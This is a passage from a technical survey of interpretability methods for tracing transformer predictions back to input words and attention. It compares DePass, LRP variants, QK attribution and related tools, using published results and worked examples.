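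Even so, the softmax did better in Hong and colleagues' comparison. Removing the top tenth of the tokens from short factual prompts changed Llama-2-7B's probability for the correct answer by 80.8% with the softmax rule, 59.4% with the proportional rule, and 64.8% with a third rule that subtracts the smallest input before dividing. They acknowledge that the softmax is a heuristic and justify it by these results.

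The comparison supports using the softmax rule to rank words in short prompts. It weakly supports treating the scores as amounts of evidence, because the test depends only on how the words are ranked. At a given neuron, all words with no input receive the same share, which adds a constant to their scores and doesn't change their ranking relative to each other.

### What DePass finds, and where it fails

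The most relevant experiment by Hong and colleagues tests whether removing the source of a signal works better than removing the tokens where it appears. They put a false statement before a factual question, which made language models answer wrongly much more often. They then used linear probes on the hidden vectors to find tokens where the model's internal state looked untruthful. A rival method, TACS, removes those tokens. DePass traces the untruthful signal at those tokens back to the words that contributed most to it, and removes the same number of words.

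| Accuracy, % | Question only | With false statement | After TACS | After DePass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CounterFact | 57.52 | 10.16 | 25.68 | 43.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CounterFact | 60.63 | 3.30 | 16.03 | 59.16 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, TruthfulQA | 71.24 | 46.14 | 60.10 | 51.90 |
| Qwen2-7B, TruthfulQA | 77.23 | 47.25 | 68.42 | 64.87 |

DePass won ten of the twelve comparisons, including all six on CounterFact, where the model completes a factual statement. The exceptions were the two Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions, used here with two answer choices per question. On the smaller Qwen2 model, TACS recovered 14 points of accuracy and DePass recovered 6. DePass won with all four Llama models on the same dataset, so the advantage of tracing depends on the model as well as the task.

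Hong and colleagues also traced SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B. In a passage on climate change and urban planning, a climate-change feature in layer 31 has an activation of 7.47 at the word "environmental". The word "climate", 21 tokens earlier, contributes +9.44, while "environmental" itself contributes −0.66. At "change", where the feature's activation is 15.69, "climate" contributes +16.50 and "change" only +0.56. The feature is displaced, like the "Despair" feature in CLIP. The traces look sensible, but they are selected examples, and the researchers did not check them by replacing "climate".

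The ranking of source words also depends on whether we score one continuation or contrast two. For "The capital of France is", DePass gives "capital" a higher score than "France" toward the continuation "Paris" (8.94 versus 5.06). But "capital" also contributes 6.00 to the alternative "known", while "France" contributes only 1.80, so "France" contributes more to the difference between the two continuations (+3.26 versus +2.94).

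DePass has done worse outside its original tests. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, compared ten ways of ranking words, including their own, on Llama-3.1-8B. They erased the top-ranked words in one run and everything else in another. The score is the correct answer's remaining probability in the second run minus that in the first, so a good ranking has a high positive score.

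| Score (higher is better) | Factual prompts | Reading comprehension | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Last-layer attention weights | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

On IMDb, the only sentiment task, removing the words that DePass ranked highest hurt the correct answer less than keeping only those words. Diluted credit could be part of the reason, since film reviews are long, but it can't be the whole reason, because DePass did reasonably well on reading passages, which are also long. The comparison comes from a paper that proposes a competing method, and it leaves out DecompX, but a result below random is still a good reason to be wary of DePass for sentiment classification.

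### Passing the score backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) runs in the opposite direction. It dates from 2015 and starts from the class score, which it passes back through the network one layer at a time. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, give the standard rule for a linear layer. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, it is

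$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j,\qquad z_j=\sum_i x_iw_{ij}+b_j.$$

Each unit $j$ distributes its relevance $R_j$ among its inputs in proportion to what each added to the unit. A neuron passes the relevance of its output unchanged to its input, where this rule divides it. The hypothetical ReLU neuron above would therefore pass +2, 0 and −1 to its three parts, as it would under DecompX's rule.

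Once attention weights, normalisation scales and neuron slopes are held constant, the path from the words to a class score is a chain of matrix multiplications. DecompX works through this chain from the words upward and LRP from the class score downward, so they must give the same word scores, apart from the effects of biases and the small constant. LRP doesn't need to store a vector for every pair of positions, but each backward pass explains only one score.

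LRP also produces a relevance score for every intermediate neuron. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, used these scores to study the language model Phi-1.5, which continued a sentence about where the ice bear lives with "Arctic". One of the most relevant neurons, in layer 17, responds to text about cold. When they switched it off and strongly activated another neuron linked to sweets, the model's output placed ice bears in a candy store.

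Achtibat and colleagues derive the fixed normalisation scale from a linear approximation around zero, because with an ordinary approximation around the input, a hidden constant term would absorb over 99% of the relevance.

Versions of LRP for transformers differ mainly in how they handle attention, where the model multiplies an attention weight by a value. CP-LRP, which Ali and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats the weights as constants and assigns all the relevance to the value. AttnLRP assigns half to the value and half to the weight, then sends the weight's half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. In the DFA example, "How" contributed +1.2 through its value. AttnLRP would leave +0.6 there and pass the other +0.6 to the attention weight, from which some may return to "How" and some may go to CLS or other words. A word's AttnLRP score therefore combines the information the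 word supplied with its effect on attention.

The even split is another convention. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. Multiplying 2 and 3 first gives the three numbers relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying 3 and 4 first gives 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one of the numbers to zero would remove the full 24. The researchers also built two small image classifiers that compute the same function in a different order, and AttnLRP's scores for the two correlated at only 0.79. Those networks had no softmax in their attention. In a standard transformer, the softmax fixes the order of multiplication, so this exact problem doesn't arise.

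Results are mixed on whether the extra path helps. Achtibat et al. removed words from IMDb reviews in order of relevance and found AttnLRP clearly ahead of CP-LRP on LLaMA 2-7B, at 2.50 to 1.72. You et al. used fine-tuned BERT classifiers and measured how well each word's relevance correlated with the effect of removing that word alone. On the SST film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On IMDb the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. When they removed words cumulatively, AttnLRP was slightly ahead on SST and CP-LRP on IMDb. The difference in results therefore comes partly from the models and partly from the measure.

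Arras and colleagues compared the methods on a task in which language models chose between singular and plural verb forms. The presumed right attribution was to the verb's subject, so a method scored a hit if it ranked the subject among its top two tokens.

| Share of hits | BERT base | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with frozen attention | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
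| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| Random | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

ALTI-Logit is a related method that freezes attention and doesn't trace the outputs of feed-forward layers further back. It was best on GPT-2 but tied for last of the three on Llama, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. The test also assumes that a model relied on the subject if it picked the right verb form, which is likely but not certain.

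LRP mainly guarantees that total relevance stays constant from layer to layer, apart from what biases absorb. This guarantee has the same limits as the check that contributions add up to the class score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that some rules give relevance to an input that has no effect on the output.

Later versions of LRP extend it without settling how to treat attention. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) adds rules for position information. Earlier versions ignored this information and lost the relevance that belonged to positions. A classifier that depends on word order needs these rules. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the record of operations that deep-learning software keeps for computing gradients, so a new architecture doesn't need its own implementation. *RelP* (2025) introduced the RelP scores for internal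 features, using LRP rules. *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists DAVE, a 2026 method that also keeps attention fixed.

Jantsch and colleagues propose a compromise that sends the target's output weights backward and combines the value, query and key paths with adjustable weights. Their method had the best overall score on all three of their datasets, but its word scores do not add up exactly to the output.

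### Choosing a method

DFA is the best first step when the feature comes from a single attention layer and the analyst wants to see which head moved the information and from which position. This completes the trace in a one-layer model, but in a twelve-layer BERT the vector at that position may contain mostly information from other words, as the vector for "is" did in the Dave example.

DecompX is the natural next step for a BERT-style classifier and short texts. Its developers tested it on such classifiers, it covers the classification head, and one forward pass gives signed word scores for all classes. For long texts, or for one score in a large model, LRP with frozen attention gives essentially the same word scores with far less memory.

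DePass is a reasonable choice for ranking the source words of a probe direction or SAE feature in a generative model, especially with short factual prompts. Its scores are less suitable when their signs and sizes matter, as in a class contrast. An analyst can keep the framework and replace the softmax with the proportional rule, though the ranking may get worse.

AttnLRP is worth running alongside a version that freezes the attention weights when a word may have affected the prediction by redirecting attention. If the two methods rank different words first, either the prediction depends on where the heads attended or AttnLRP's even split of relevance between attention weights and values has misplaced some of the credit, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

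## Explaining why a head attended where it did

Suppose a head writes the feature "asks for a quantity" at CLS and takes nearly all its information from two words, "many" and "world". Their exponentiated attention scores are 3 and 1, so their attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Before weighting, "many" supplies a value of +2 to the feature and "world" supplies 0. The activation is therefore 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 1.5. DFA, like any method that freezes attention, credits all of it to "many" and none to "world".

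Deleting "world" sends all the attention to "many", and the activation rises to 2.0. So "world" lowered the activation by 0.5 just by taking a quarter of the attention.

A word can even have a positive contribution and still lower the output. If "world" had a value of +1, DFA would credit it with +0.25 of an activation of 1.75, but deleting it would again raise the activation to 2.0. For a word with weight $a_j$ and value $v_j$, a small increase in its attention score $s_j$ changes the output $o$ at the rate

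$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_j}=a_j\,(v_j-o).$$

Attracting more attention therefore raises the output only if the word's value is higher than the output already is.

Freezing attention also leaves out the querying position's effect on where the head attends. A feature at CLS may cause the head to attend to quantity words, but the attribution gives that feature no credit for the information the head moves from those words.

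Many tracing methods still have these limits. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces features through an image generator and treats the attention weights as constants. The paper acknowledges that this explains where information flows but not why the model attends there, and it leaves that harder problem to future work.

### Splitting an attention score

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) proposed QK attribution, named after the query and the key, to explain why a head attends where it does. Their team at Anthropic had earlier built attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features affect one another on a single prompt. The graphs held attention fixed, and they were useless for many prompts because the choice of where to attend was the crux of the computation.

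QK attribution uses the fact that an attention score, before the softmax, is a product of two vectors. If a sparse autoencoder has split both vectors into features, a bias $b$ and a reconstruction error $e$, the score becomes

$$s_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\Big(\sum_k f_k d_k+b+e_i\Big)\,W_QW_K^{\top}\Big(\sum_l f'_l d_l+b+e_j\Big)^{\!\top},$$

where $f_k$ are the activations at the querying position and $f'_l$ those at the source. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every pair of parts, and the terms add up exactly to the score. The analyst lists them by size and reads the labels on both sides. If the model normalises its vectors before attention, the usual fixed-scale repair comes first.

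Each feature pair's term is the product of the two activations and a coefficient that depends only on the model's weights. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats these coefficients as a description of the head that holds for every input. *Interactions between crosscoder features* suggests computing the coefficients for all pairs once and reusing them. In that paper's example from a small story-writing model, one pair of features interacts much more strongly than any other pair active at the two positions.

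In the invented example, the two words might have attention scores of 1.1 and 0, which give exponentiated scores of about 3 and exactly 1.

| Query side × key side | To "many" | To "world" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Classification token" × "quantity word" | +0.9 | 0 | +0.9 |
| Bias × "quantity word" | +0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Bias × "noun" | 0 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| "Classification token" × bias | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
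| Terms with a reconstruction error | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Total | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |

A term with the bias on the query side describes a standing preference. Here, the head favours quantity words whatever the querying position contains.

The fourth row is the second-largest feature term for "many", but it has no effect on where the head attends. It adds the same amount to the score of every source position, so it cancels in the softmax, as a constant added to every class score does. The last column, which contrasts the two scores, therefore explains why "many" gets three times as much attention as "world". (In models that normalise just before attention, the bias can differ in scale between positions, and the cancellation is then only approximate.)

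### Which heads carried the contribution

Most of a model's heads may have little to do with a given prediction, so Kamath and colleagues select heads by their loadings. For a source feature with activation $f_s$ and direction $v_s$ at position $j$, and a target feature with activation $f_t$ and direction $v_t$ at position $i$ one layer later, the loading of head $h$ is

$$\text{loading}_h=f_s f_t\,a^h_{ij}\,\big(v_sW_V^hW_O^h\big)\cdot v_t .$$

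This is the part of the connection between the two features that passes through that head. For a classifier's last attention layer, replacing $f_tv_t$ with the difference in class weights gives each head's direct contribution to the class contrast, ignoring later normalisation and feed-forward steps.

The restriction to neighbouring layers matters because the number of possible routes multiplies with each layer crossed. With 12 heads in each of three layers, there are 1,728 ways to pass through one head per layer, not counting the positions where a route could stop on the way. Kamath and colleagues therefore train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and trace one layer at a time. However, the steps through feed-forward layers are then no longer linear, so an attribution may hold only for the prompt at hand. The researchers also tried transcoders with separate features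 for the attention layers, but found that reconstruction errors built up across layers and dominated the attributions.

### Is a banana yellow?

The case closest to classification is a yes/no question. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, was told to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and answered "Yes". When "red" replaced "yellow", it answered "No".

Kamath and colleagues traced both answers backwards. "Yes" drew on features for correct answers, which drew on a feature for plausible properties of things. "No" drew on features for false statements, which drew on a feature for discordant statements. Both the plausible-property and discordance features received strong input from the word "banana", mostly through generic noun features and some banana features. The mix differed slightly between the prompts, but not in a way that explained the opposite answers.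 A trace with frozen attention would end here, with "banana" as evidence for "Yes" in one prompt and for "No" in the other.

The head loadings showed that one set of heads, called concordance heads, carried the information from "banana" in the yellow prompt, while another set, called discordance heads, carried it in the red prompt. QK attribution then explained why each set attended to "banana". The query at the colour word contained a colour feature, and the key at "banana" contained banana features. Yellow and banana together raised the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while red and banana had the opposite effect.

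To test this, Kamath and colleagues kept the yellow prompt but changed the query-side input to these heads, strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped to "No" at moderate strengths. Scaling the output of a single head could also flip an answer, though scaling several together had a stronger effect. Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads required a stronger intervention than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. The researchers suggest that several checks may have to succeed to produce a "Yes", while one clear mismatch is enough to produce a "No".

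The first intervention is more convincing because it changes only the features identified in the attribution, and the attention moves as predicted. Scaling one head flips the answer, which shows that the head can determine the answer, but not how much it contributed to the original "Yes".

The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23?" from "18+6=23?". At "23", a feature for numbers five apart interacted with the features for "5" or "6". The researchers found no clear evidence in either case that the model first computed the right answer and then compared it with the stated one.

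Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced a public tracer for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. The tracer, based on work by the OpenMOSS group, replaces the attention layers with trained sparse units and lists, for each unit, the features and feature pairs that contributed most to its attention.

### What the terms leave out

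QK attribution explains an attention score, but the model uses the attention weight, which also depends on the scores of all the other positions. Comparing two positions, as in the table, accounts for only one of those other scores at a time, and a 500-token text has 499 possible comparisons for each head. Kamath and colleagues compute the terms for every position, including negative terms, but have no automatic way to find the ones that kept attention away from other words.

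Positional information is also missing. Many current models use rotary embeddings, which change how the query and key are compared depending on the two tokens' positions, so part of the score doesn't come from anything in the residual stream. This gap matters for a prompt about visiting "Aunt Sally" that ends with a second "Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". Heads at the second "Aunt" attend to "Sally" partly because of a feature for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed that feature from the key side in a selected 3–10% of the heads, the model named other aunts instead. The researchers had to change so many heads partly because later heads appear to compensate. But an earlier step in the same circuit relies on "Sally" attending to the title "Aunt", and the feature pairs don't explain how a name would attend to the nearest title if the text contained several.

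Reconstruction errors can end a trace early. Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended by attending to the option with a "correct answer" feature. The researchers tested this by weakening the feature at the right option and adding it to wrong ones. When they tried to trace how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, they found that features for the year and for the end of the war were involved, but the error terms hid the inputs from other tokens. The explanation therefore covers only how the model selected the option it had marked as correct.

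Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid autoencoders altogether. The analyst starts with a hypothesis, for example that a head attends to a word because it belongs to the category in the question. The method averages the products of queries and keys over pairs where the category matches, and subtracts the average over pairs where it doesn't:

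$$\Delta C=\mathbb{E}[qk^{\top}\mid\text{match}]-\mathbb{E}[qk^{\top}\mid\text{no match}].$$

If the two groups are otherwise equal, only the effect of the match remains. A singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into paired directions, then gives the query and key directions that represent the category.

In Llama 3.1-8B, one direction was enough for each of five categories, such as fruits and vehicles. Swapping two words' coordinates in the space spanned by these five directions moved much of the attention from one word to the other, far more than the same swap in a random five-dimensional space. Some of the attention did not move, so the head must also have used other information.

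The researchers also studied prompts that put nine objects in labelled boxes and then ask which box holds one of them, such as the jam. Some heads attended to the correct box based partly on the order in which the objects appeared and partly on the object's identity. Changing both moved most of the attention, while changing only one moved less. In one example, Lee and colleagues split each box's attention score into a part for order, a part for identity and an unexplained remainder.

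That remainder makes the method useful for checking a proposed reason. An analyst who suspects that CLS attended to "many" because it is a quantity word could measure how much of the score that property accounts for. But the method can only test reasons the analyst already has in mind. If two proposed features overlap, their shared part of the score is credited to whichever one the analyst removes first.

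### When one word blocks another

QK attribution leaves competition to manual inspection, but competition is common enough to need its own rules. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of rules in GPT-2 Small. It aims to recover rules from a model with ordinary attention, unlike the earlier work Friedman led on Transformer Programs, where each head's rule is a short table.

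They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on the output of every attention head, and used an existing one with 24,576 features to name the head's inputs. They calculated two scores from the weights to describe how an input feature affects an output feature. The value score measures how much the input feature raises or lowers the output feature if the head attends to the input feature. The attention score measures how strongly a given query feature makes the head attend to the input feature.

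A skip-gram rule pairs a query feature with a key feature that it attends to and that has a positive value score. One first-layer feature is active at "then" if "If" came earlier, which gives the rule "If … then". Other features need a long list of alternative rules. A feature about cars, for example, responds to combinations such as "vehicle … cruise" and "truck … seat".

Key and query features can form about 604 million pairs. For each output feature, the researchers took the 100 keys with the highest value scores and, for each key, the 100 queries with the highest attention scores. They ranked these 10,000 pairs by the product of the two scores or by a gradient measured on a small set of texts. The rules predict that the output feature is active whenever at least one selected pair is present.

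Around 100 skip-gram rules described a majority of the features well, and adding pairs improved the approximation. The gradient ranking found more of the true activations with fewer pairs (higher recall), but more of its predictions were false positives (lower precision). Features in later layers needed more pairs and still had lower F1 scores. The researchers think the input features may be partly responsible.

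The test was also fairly easy. It compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with random ones, and Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that an overly broad rule can pass this test. They also assigned a precision of 1 to any set of rules that never predicted an activation, which inflates the precision of very short rule lists.

Absence rules describe features that another word can switch off. One first-layer feature is active at "com" near the end of a web address, because "com" attends to "://". If the address contains "twitter", the feature's activation falls. The scores show why:

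| Source attended to from "com" | Attention score | Value score |
|---|---|---|
| "://" | 0.079 | +0.119 |
| "twitter" | 0.097 | −0.007 |

The value score of "twitter" is close to zero, so "twitter" lowers the activation mainly by drawing attention away from "://". This is the same effect as in the invented example with "many" and "world", but in a real model. DFA would give "twitter" almost no contribution, and someone looking only at texts that activate the feature would probably label the feature "web addresses" and miss the exception.

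Such distractors exist for many features but appear in a smaller share of texts. In the first layer, Friedman and colleagues report absence rules for over a quarter of features, and at least one distractor for over a third of the features with skip-gram rules. Across the model, most skip-gram features have a distractor, and the share grows in later layers. These figures come from the weights and show only that a distractor exists. In text, a distractor appeared in 5% to 25% of the examples that contained the matching skip-gram pattern, and activations were lower on average in the examples with a distractor. For first-layer features, the researchers also put one to four copies of a distracting word in front of texts, and the activation fell further with each added copy.

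Distractors of this kind will leave most attention features in a single prediction unaffected, but an explanation that never checks for them will be wrong in a substantial minority of cases.

Competition also produces counting rules. Suppose the exponentiated score is 3 for the start of the text and 1 for each occurrence of "games". One occurrence gets 25% of the attention, two together get 40% and three get 50%, so the head's output depends on the count. GPT-2 Small has a first-layer feature that tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. Friedman and colleagues isolated only a few examples of such rules.

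The feature that attracts a head's attention is often not the one that supplies the information, but all of these rules treat the two as the same. A head that always attends to the previous word selects it by position, but the information it carries over depends on the word's meaning. The rules also assume one feature on each side, whereas Kamath and colleagues found several independent pairs acting in the same heads.

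### Tracing attention through the softmax

ACC++, the method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026), starts from one attention weight and tries to find the smallest set of signals whose removal would push the weight below a threshold. A signal is what one earlier component wrote in one of the directions the head compares. The method estimates each signal's effect with integrated gradients, computed through the softmax over all positions, so it includes the competing positions automatically. It then removes the signals with the largest effects one at a time, recalculating the weight after each removal.

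The same idea applies to the terms in the invented table, here with a threshold of 0.5. Dropping the +0.9 term reduces the weight on "many" from 0.75 to 0.55. Dropping the +0.3 term as well brings it to about 0.48, below the threshold, so these two terms would form the explanation. The term that adds −0.4 to both positions would never appear, because removing it doesn't change the weights.

Accounting properly for competition for attention, along with defining signals more finely, removes many unnecessary connections from the trace. Franco and colleagues traced prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which the model should complete with "Mary". ACC++ reduced the average number of connections from 639 with their earlier method to 154 for GPT-2 Small, and from 7,086 to 215 for Gemma-2 2B. It also handles rotary position information by rotating the token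 vectors before the analysis.

The traces showed that one head in GPT-2 Small attends to the right name for different reasons in different prompts. It responded to a signal for the second item in a pair when the name to be repeated came second, and to more general signals about parallel structure when that name came first. A list of the important heads would not show this difference, because it would be nearly the same in both cases.

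The labels for such signals are less reliable than the traces. A language model wrote them, and a language-model judge tested whether they matched strongly activating texts better than random texts. By this standard, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small were interpretable, but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused a feed-forward layer to write a signal. Its criterion concerns the attention weight, so a signal can be necessary for the attention but not for the prediction.

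### One head, many reasons

An explanation of one attention weight is a poor basis for labeling a head's function. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) introduced a tool that shows what a head does across a large sample of text and computes QK attributions for any pair of tokens. They used it to re-examine heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that had seemed to have a single function.

One head, already known for measuring line length, also linked the pieces of long words and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". Individual attributions for the years suggested a simple rule that covered 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tested every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had shown that limit, so correct explanations of several predictions can still lead to a rule that is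 wrong for the next one.

Another head, which selects answers to multiple-choice questions, also selected the relevant content in an example with a sentiment-classification function. The query and key features were entirely different, but in both cases the query features represented that a certain kind of content was about to come, and the key features marked where that content was. Luger and colleagues think the head has one general behaviour, though they aren't fully convinced.

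A head may attend to a word for reasons that have nothing to do with that word. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The strongest term in the QK attribution paired an Ivory Coast feature with a Zambian feature at "a". An earlier head had copied the Zambian feature there from the name of a Zambian charity. The attending head tends to link a place with something that doesn't belong to it. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they substituted each of the other 51 African countries, the median attention was 0.27.

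Luger and colleagues also concede that their tool examines one pair of tokens at a time. A head might attend to one kind of word when that kind is present and to another kind otherwise, by giving the first a higher score, and the tool would not show this.

### Training attention to be sparse

Instead of untangling dozens of heads after the fact, one can train the model to use fewer connections. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, did this with two pretrained language models, GPT-2 and the seven-billion-parameter OLMo. They put a gate on every connection between two positions in every head:

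$$\text{output}_i=\sum_j g_{ij}\,a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad g_{ij}\in\{0,1\},\qquad P(g_{ij}=1)=\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j).$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the match between query and key into a probability that the gate is open. Further training reduces the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss below a set limit. If the loss exceeds the limit, training puts more weight on accuracy until the loss falls back below it.

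After training, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its possible connections and OLMo 0.44%. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the influence from the features for "large" to the answer "small". In the original GPT-2, more than forty heads carried the same share. All five read from the position of "large" and wrote directly to the last position, without a chain of intermediate heads. Their keys depended on features for "opposite" and "large", which broadly agrees with what Kamath and colleagues found for a similar prompt in Haiku.

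That prompt is more favourable than average. Across ten attribution graphs, explaining 90% of a connection took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer position pairs than in the original model. Computing the attributions for one graph took minutes instead of hours, because closed connections have an attribution of exactly zero.

Performance fell only slightly. The limits allowed the loss to rise from 3.48 to 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to 2.29 for OLMo, and both models ended within 0.01 of these limits. An increase of 0.02 means the model gives the correct next token about 2% less probability on geometric average, and an increase of 0.04 about 4% less. OLMo also largely kept its scores on a range of benchmarks.

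Even with sparsity, words compete for attention because the gates apply after the softmax. A word behind a closed gate still takes its share. In the invented example, closing the gate on "world" would leave the activation at 1.5, while deleting the word would still raise it to 2.0.

Like removing layer normalisation by fine-tuning, sparse training produces a different model, so it can't explain a prediction an existing classifier has made. The method makes more sense for a developer who can train the classifier this way before deploying it, though Draye and colleagues tested it only on models that predict the next word.

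## Why a position's score is not the score of its word

By the last layer of a transformer classifier, attention has added information from other words to every position, so the class score at the position of "world" depends partly on other words. Readers often explain a prediction by colouring each word according to the score at its position. This can mislead them even when the classifier averages over positions, which makes the position scores average to the score of the whole text.

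### Two ways to add up the same table

The table below splits NUM minus LOC for "How many people live in the world?" by the position where the classifier reads the evidence and by the word the evidence came from. The numbers are invented, and the question's other tokens contribute nothing.

| Scored position | From "how" | From "many" | From "world" | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "how" | +1.2 | +0.3 | 0 | +1.5 |
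| "many" | +0.9 | +0.6 | 0 | +1.5 |
| "world" | +1.7 | +0.7 | −1.5 | +0.9 |
| Column total | +3.8 | +1.6 | −1.5 | +3.9 |

The row for "world" totals 0.9 in favor of NUM, while the column for "world" totals 1.5 against it. The row totals and the column totals each add up to 3.9, so comparing the sum with the model's score can't show which set an explanation used.

A row total shows which class the final vector at a position favours, which is what matters in token labelling. It also shows how much each position adds to an average. A column total shows how much of the evidence came from a given word, which is what most people take a coloured word to mean.

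The two views differ because information moved between positions. The diagonal of the table, where each word is scored at its own position, adds up to only +0.3. The other +3.6 comes from words' effects at other positions. Without that movement, every row total would equal the matching column total. Such movement also explains why nearly every token in the real TREC question favoured NUM.

In a classifier that uses only the CLS position, only the CLS row of such a table affects the prediction. The analyst needs that row's entries, one for each source word.

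DFA can fill in the table for a model with one attention layer. For a deeper model, DecompX's output before averaging is the whole table. Both methods freeze attention, so column totals don't reliably predict the effect of deleting a word.

### How much of a vector still belongs to its word

Row and column totals would nearly agree if each final vector still depended mostly on its own word. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, tested this on the smaller BERT with 408 examples from a paraphrase dataset, averaging 58 tokens. For each vector $e_j^l$ at position $j$ after layer $l$, they measured how sensitive it was to each input embedding $x_i$ and turned the sensitivities into shares:

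$$c_{ij}^{\,l}=\frac{\lVert \partial e_j^{\,l}/\partial x_i\rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j^{\,l}/\partial x_k\rVert}.$$

| After layer | Median share of the position's own word | Positions where another word has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

After the last layer, a position's own word typically accounts for only 10.7% of the sensitivity, and other tokens account for the rest. That is still about six times an equal share among 58 tokens, and the position's own word is the largest single contributor 70% of the time. Close neighbours supply much of the remainder, although the share from words more than ten places away grows in the later layers. CLS does not follow this local pattern.

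These shares have no sign and aren't tied to a class. A word with a 10% share of the vector could supply all or none of the evidence for a label. The figures therefore show how risky the colouring is in general, but they can't be used to correct a particular heat map.

*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) seems to contradict Brunner and colleagues, who found that context contributed over two thirds after a single layer. It compared the length of the vector a position receives from its context with the length of the vector it keeps of its own. Context made up considerably less than half of an attention block's output in BERT-like models.

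Much of the gap could come from how the two studies add up the context. Suppose a position keeps a vector of length 1 and receives a vector of length 0.04 from each of 57 other tokens. Adding the lengths gives 2.28 for the context, so the position's own word has a share of 30%. But if the 57 vectors are perpendicular to each other, their sum has a length of only 0.30, and the word's share is 77%. The 2021 ratio adds the vectors before measuring the length, so contributions in different directions partly cancel. It also covers only one attention block at a time, and even modest mixing accumulates across layers. A position that kept 83% of its own share in each of twelve layers would end at about 11%.

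The word at a position can still be recovered from its vector after mixing. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from the last layer's vectors back to the input embeddings, and 93% of the time the nearest embedding in the same text was the right one. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) recovers a language model's exact prompt from the vectors at all positions of one layer. This is sometimes a reason to name a vector after its word, but it doesn't make the class score at that position the word's score. For example, the vector at "world" can identify the word perfectly and still favour NUM.

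Studies of newer models also find strong mixing, though they measure different things. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, calculated how evenly heads spread their attention in language models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. They describe broad mixing in roughly the first fifth of the layers, little mixing until about 85% of the way through, and then sharply focused attention, often on the same or the previous token. The first phase varies in length and lasts only one layer in some models. On this account, a position picks up much of its context early and carries it through most of the network. But the spread of attention doesn't measure a word's share of a vector, because a head can spread its attention widely and still add very little to the vector.

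*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) compares the lengths of the token embedding and the contextual part in GPT-2 Medium, an older model. The token embedding stays at about 3.1, while the contextual part grows from 6.3 near the start to 9.7 in the last layer. The two parts point in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.35, which the paper interprets as context overwriting the word's identity. If the contextual part is everything that the layers added, it also includes what feed-forward layers computed from the word itself, so its length overstates how much information was mixed in from other positions.

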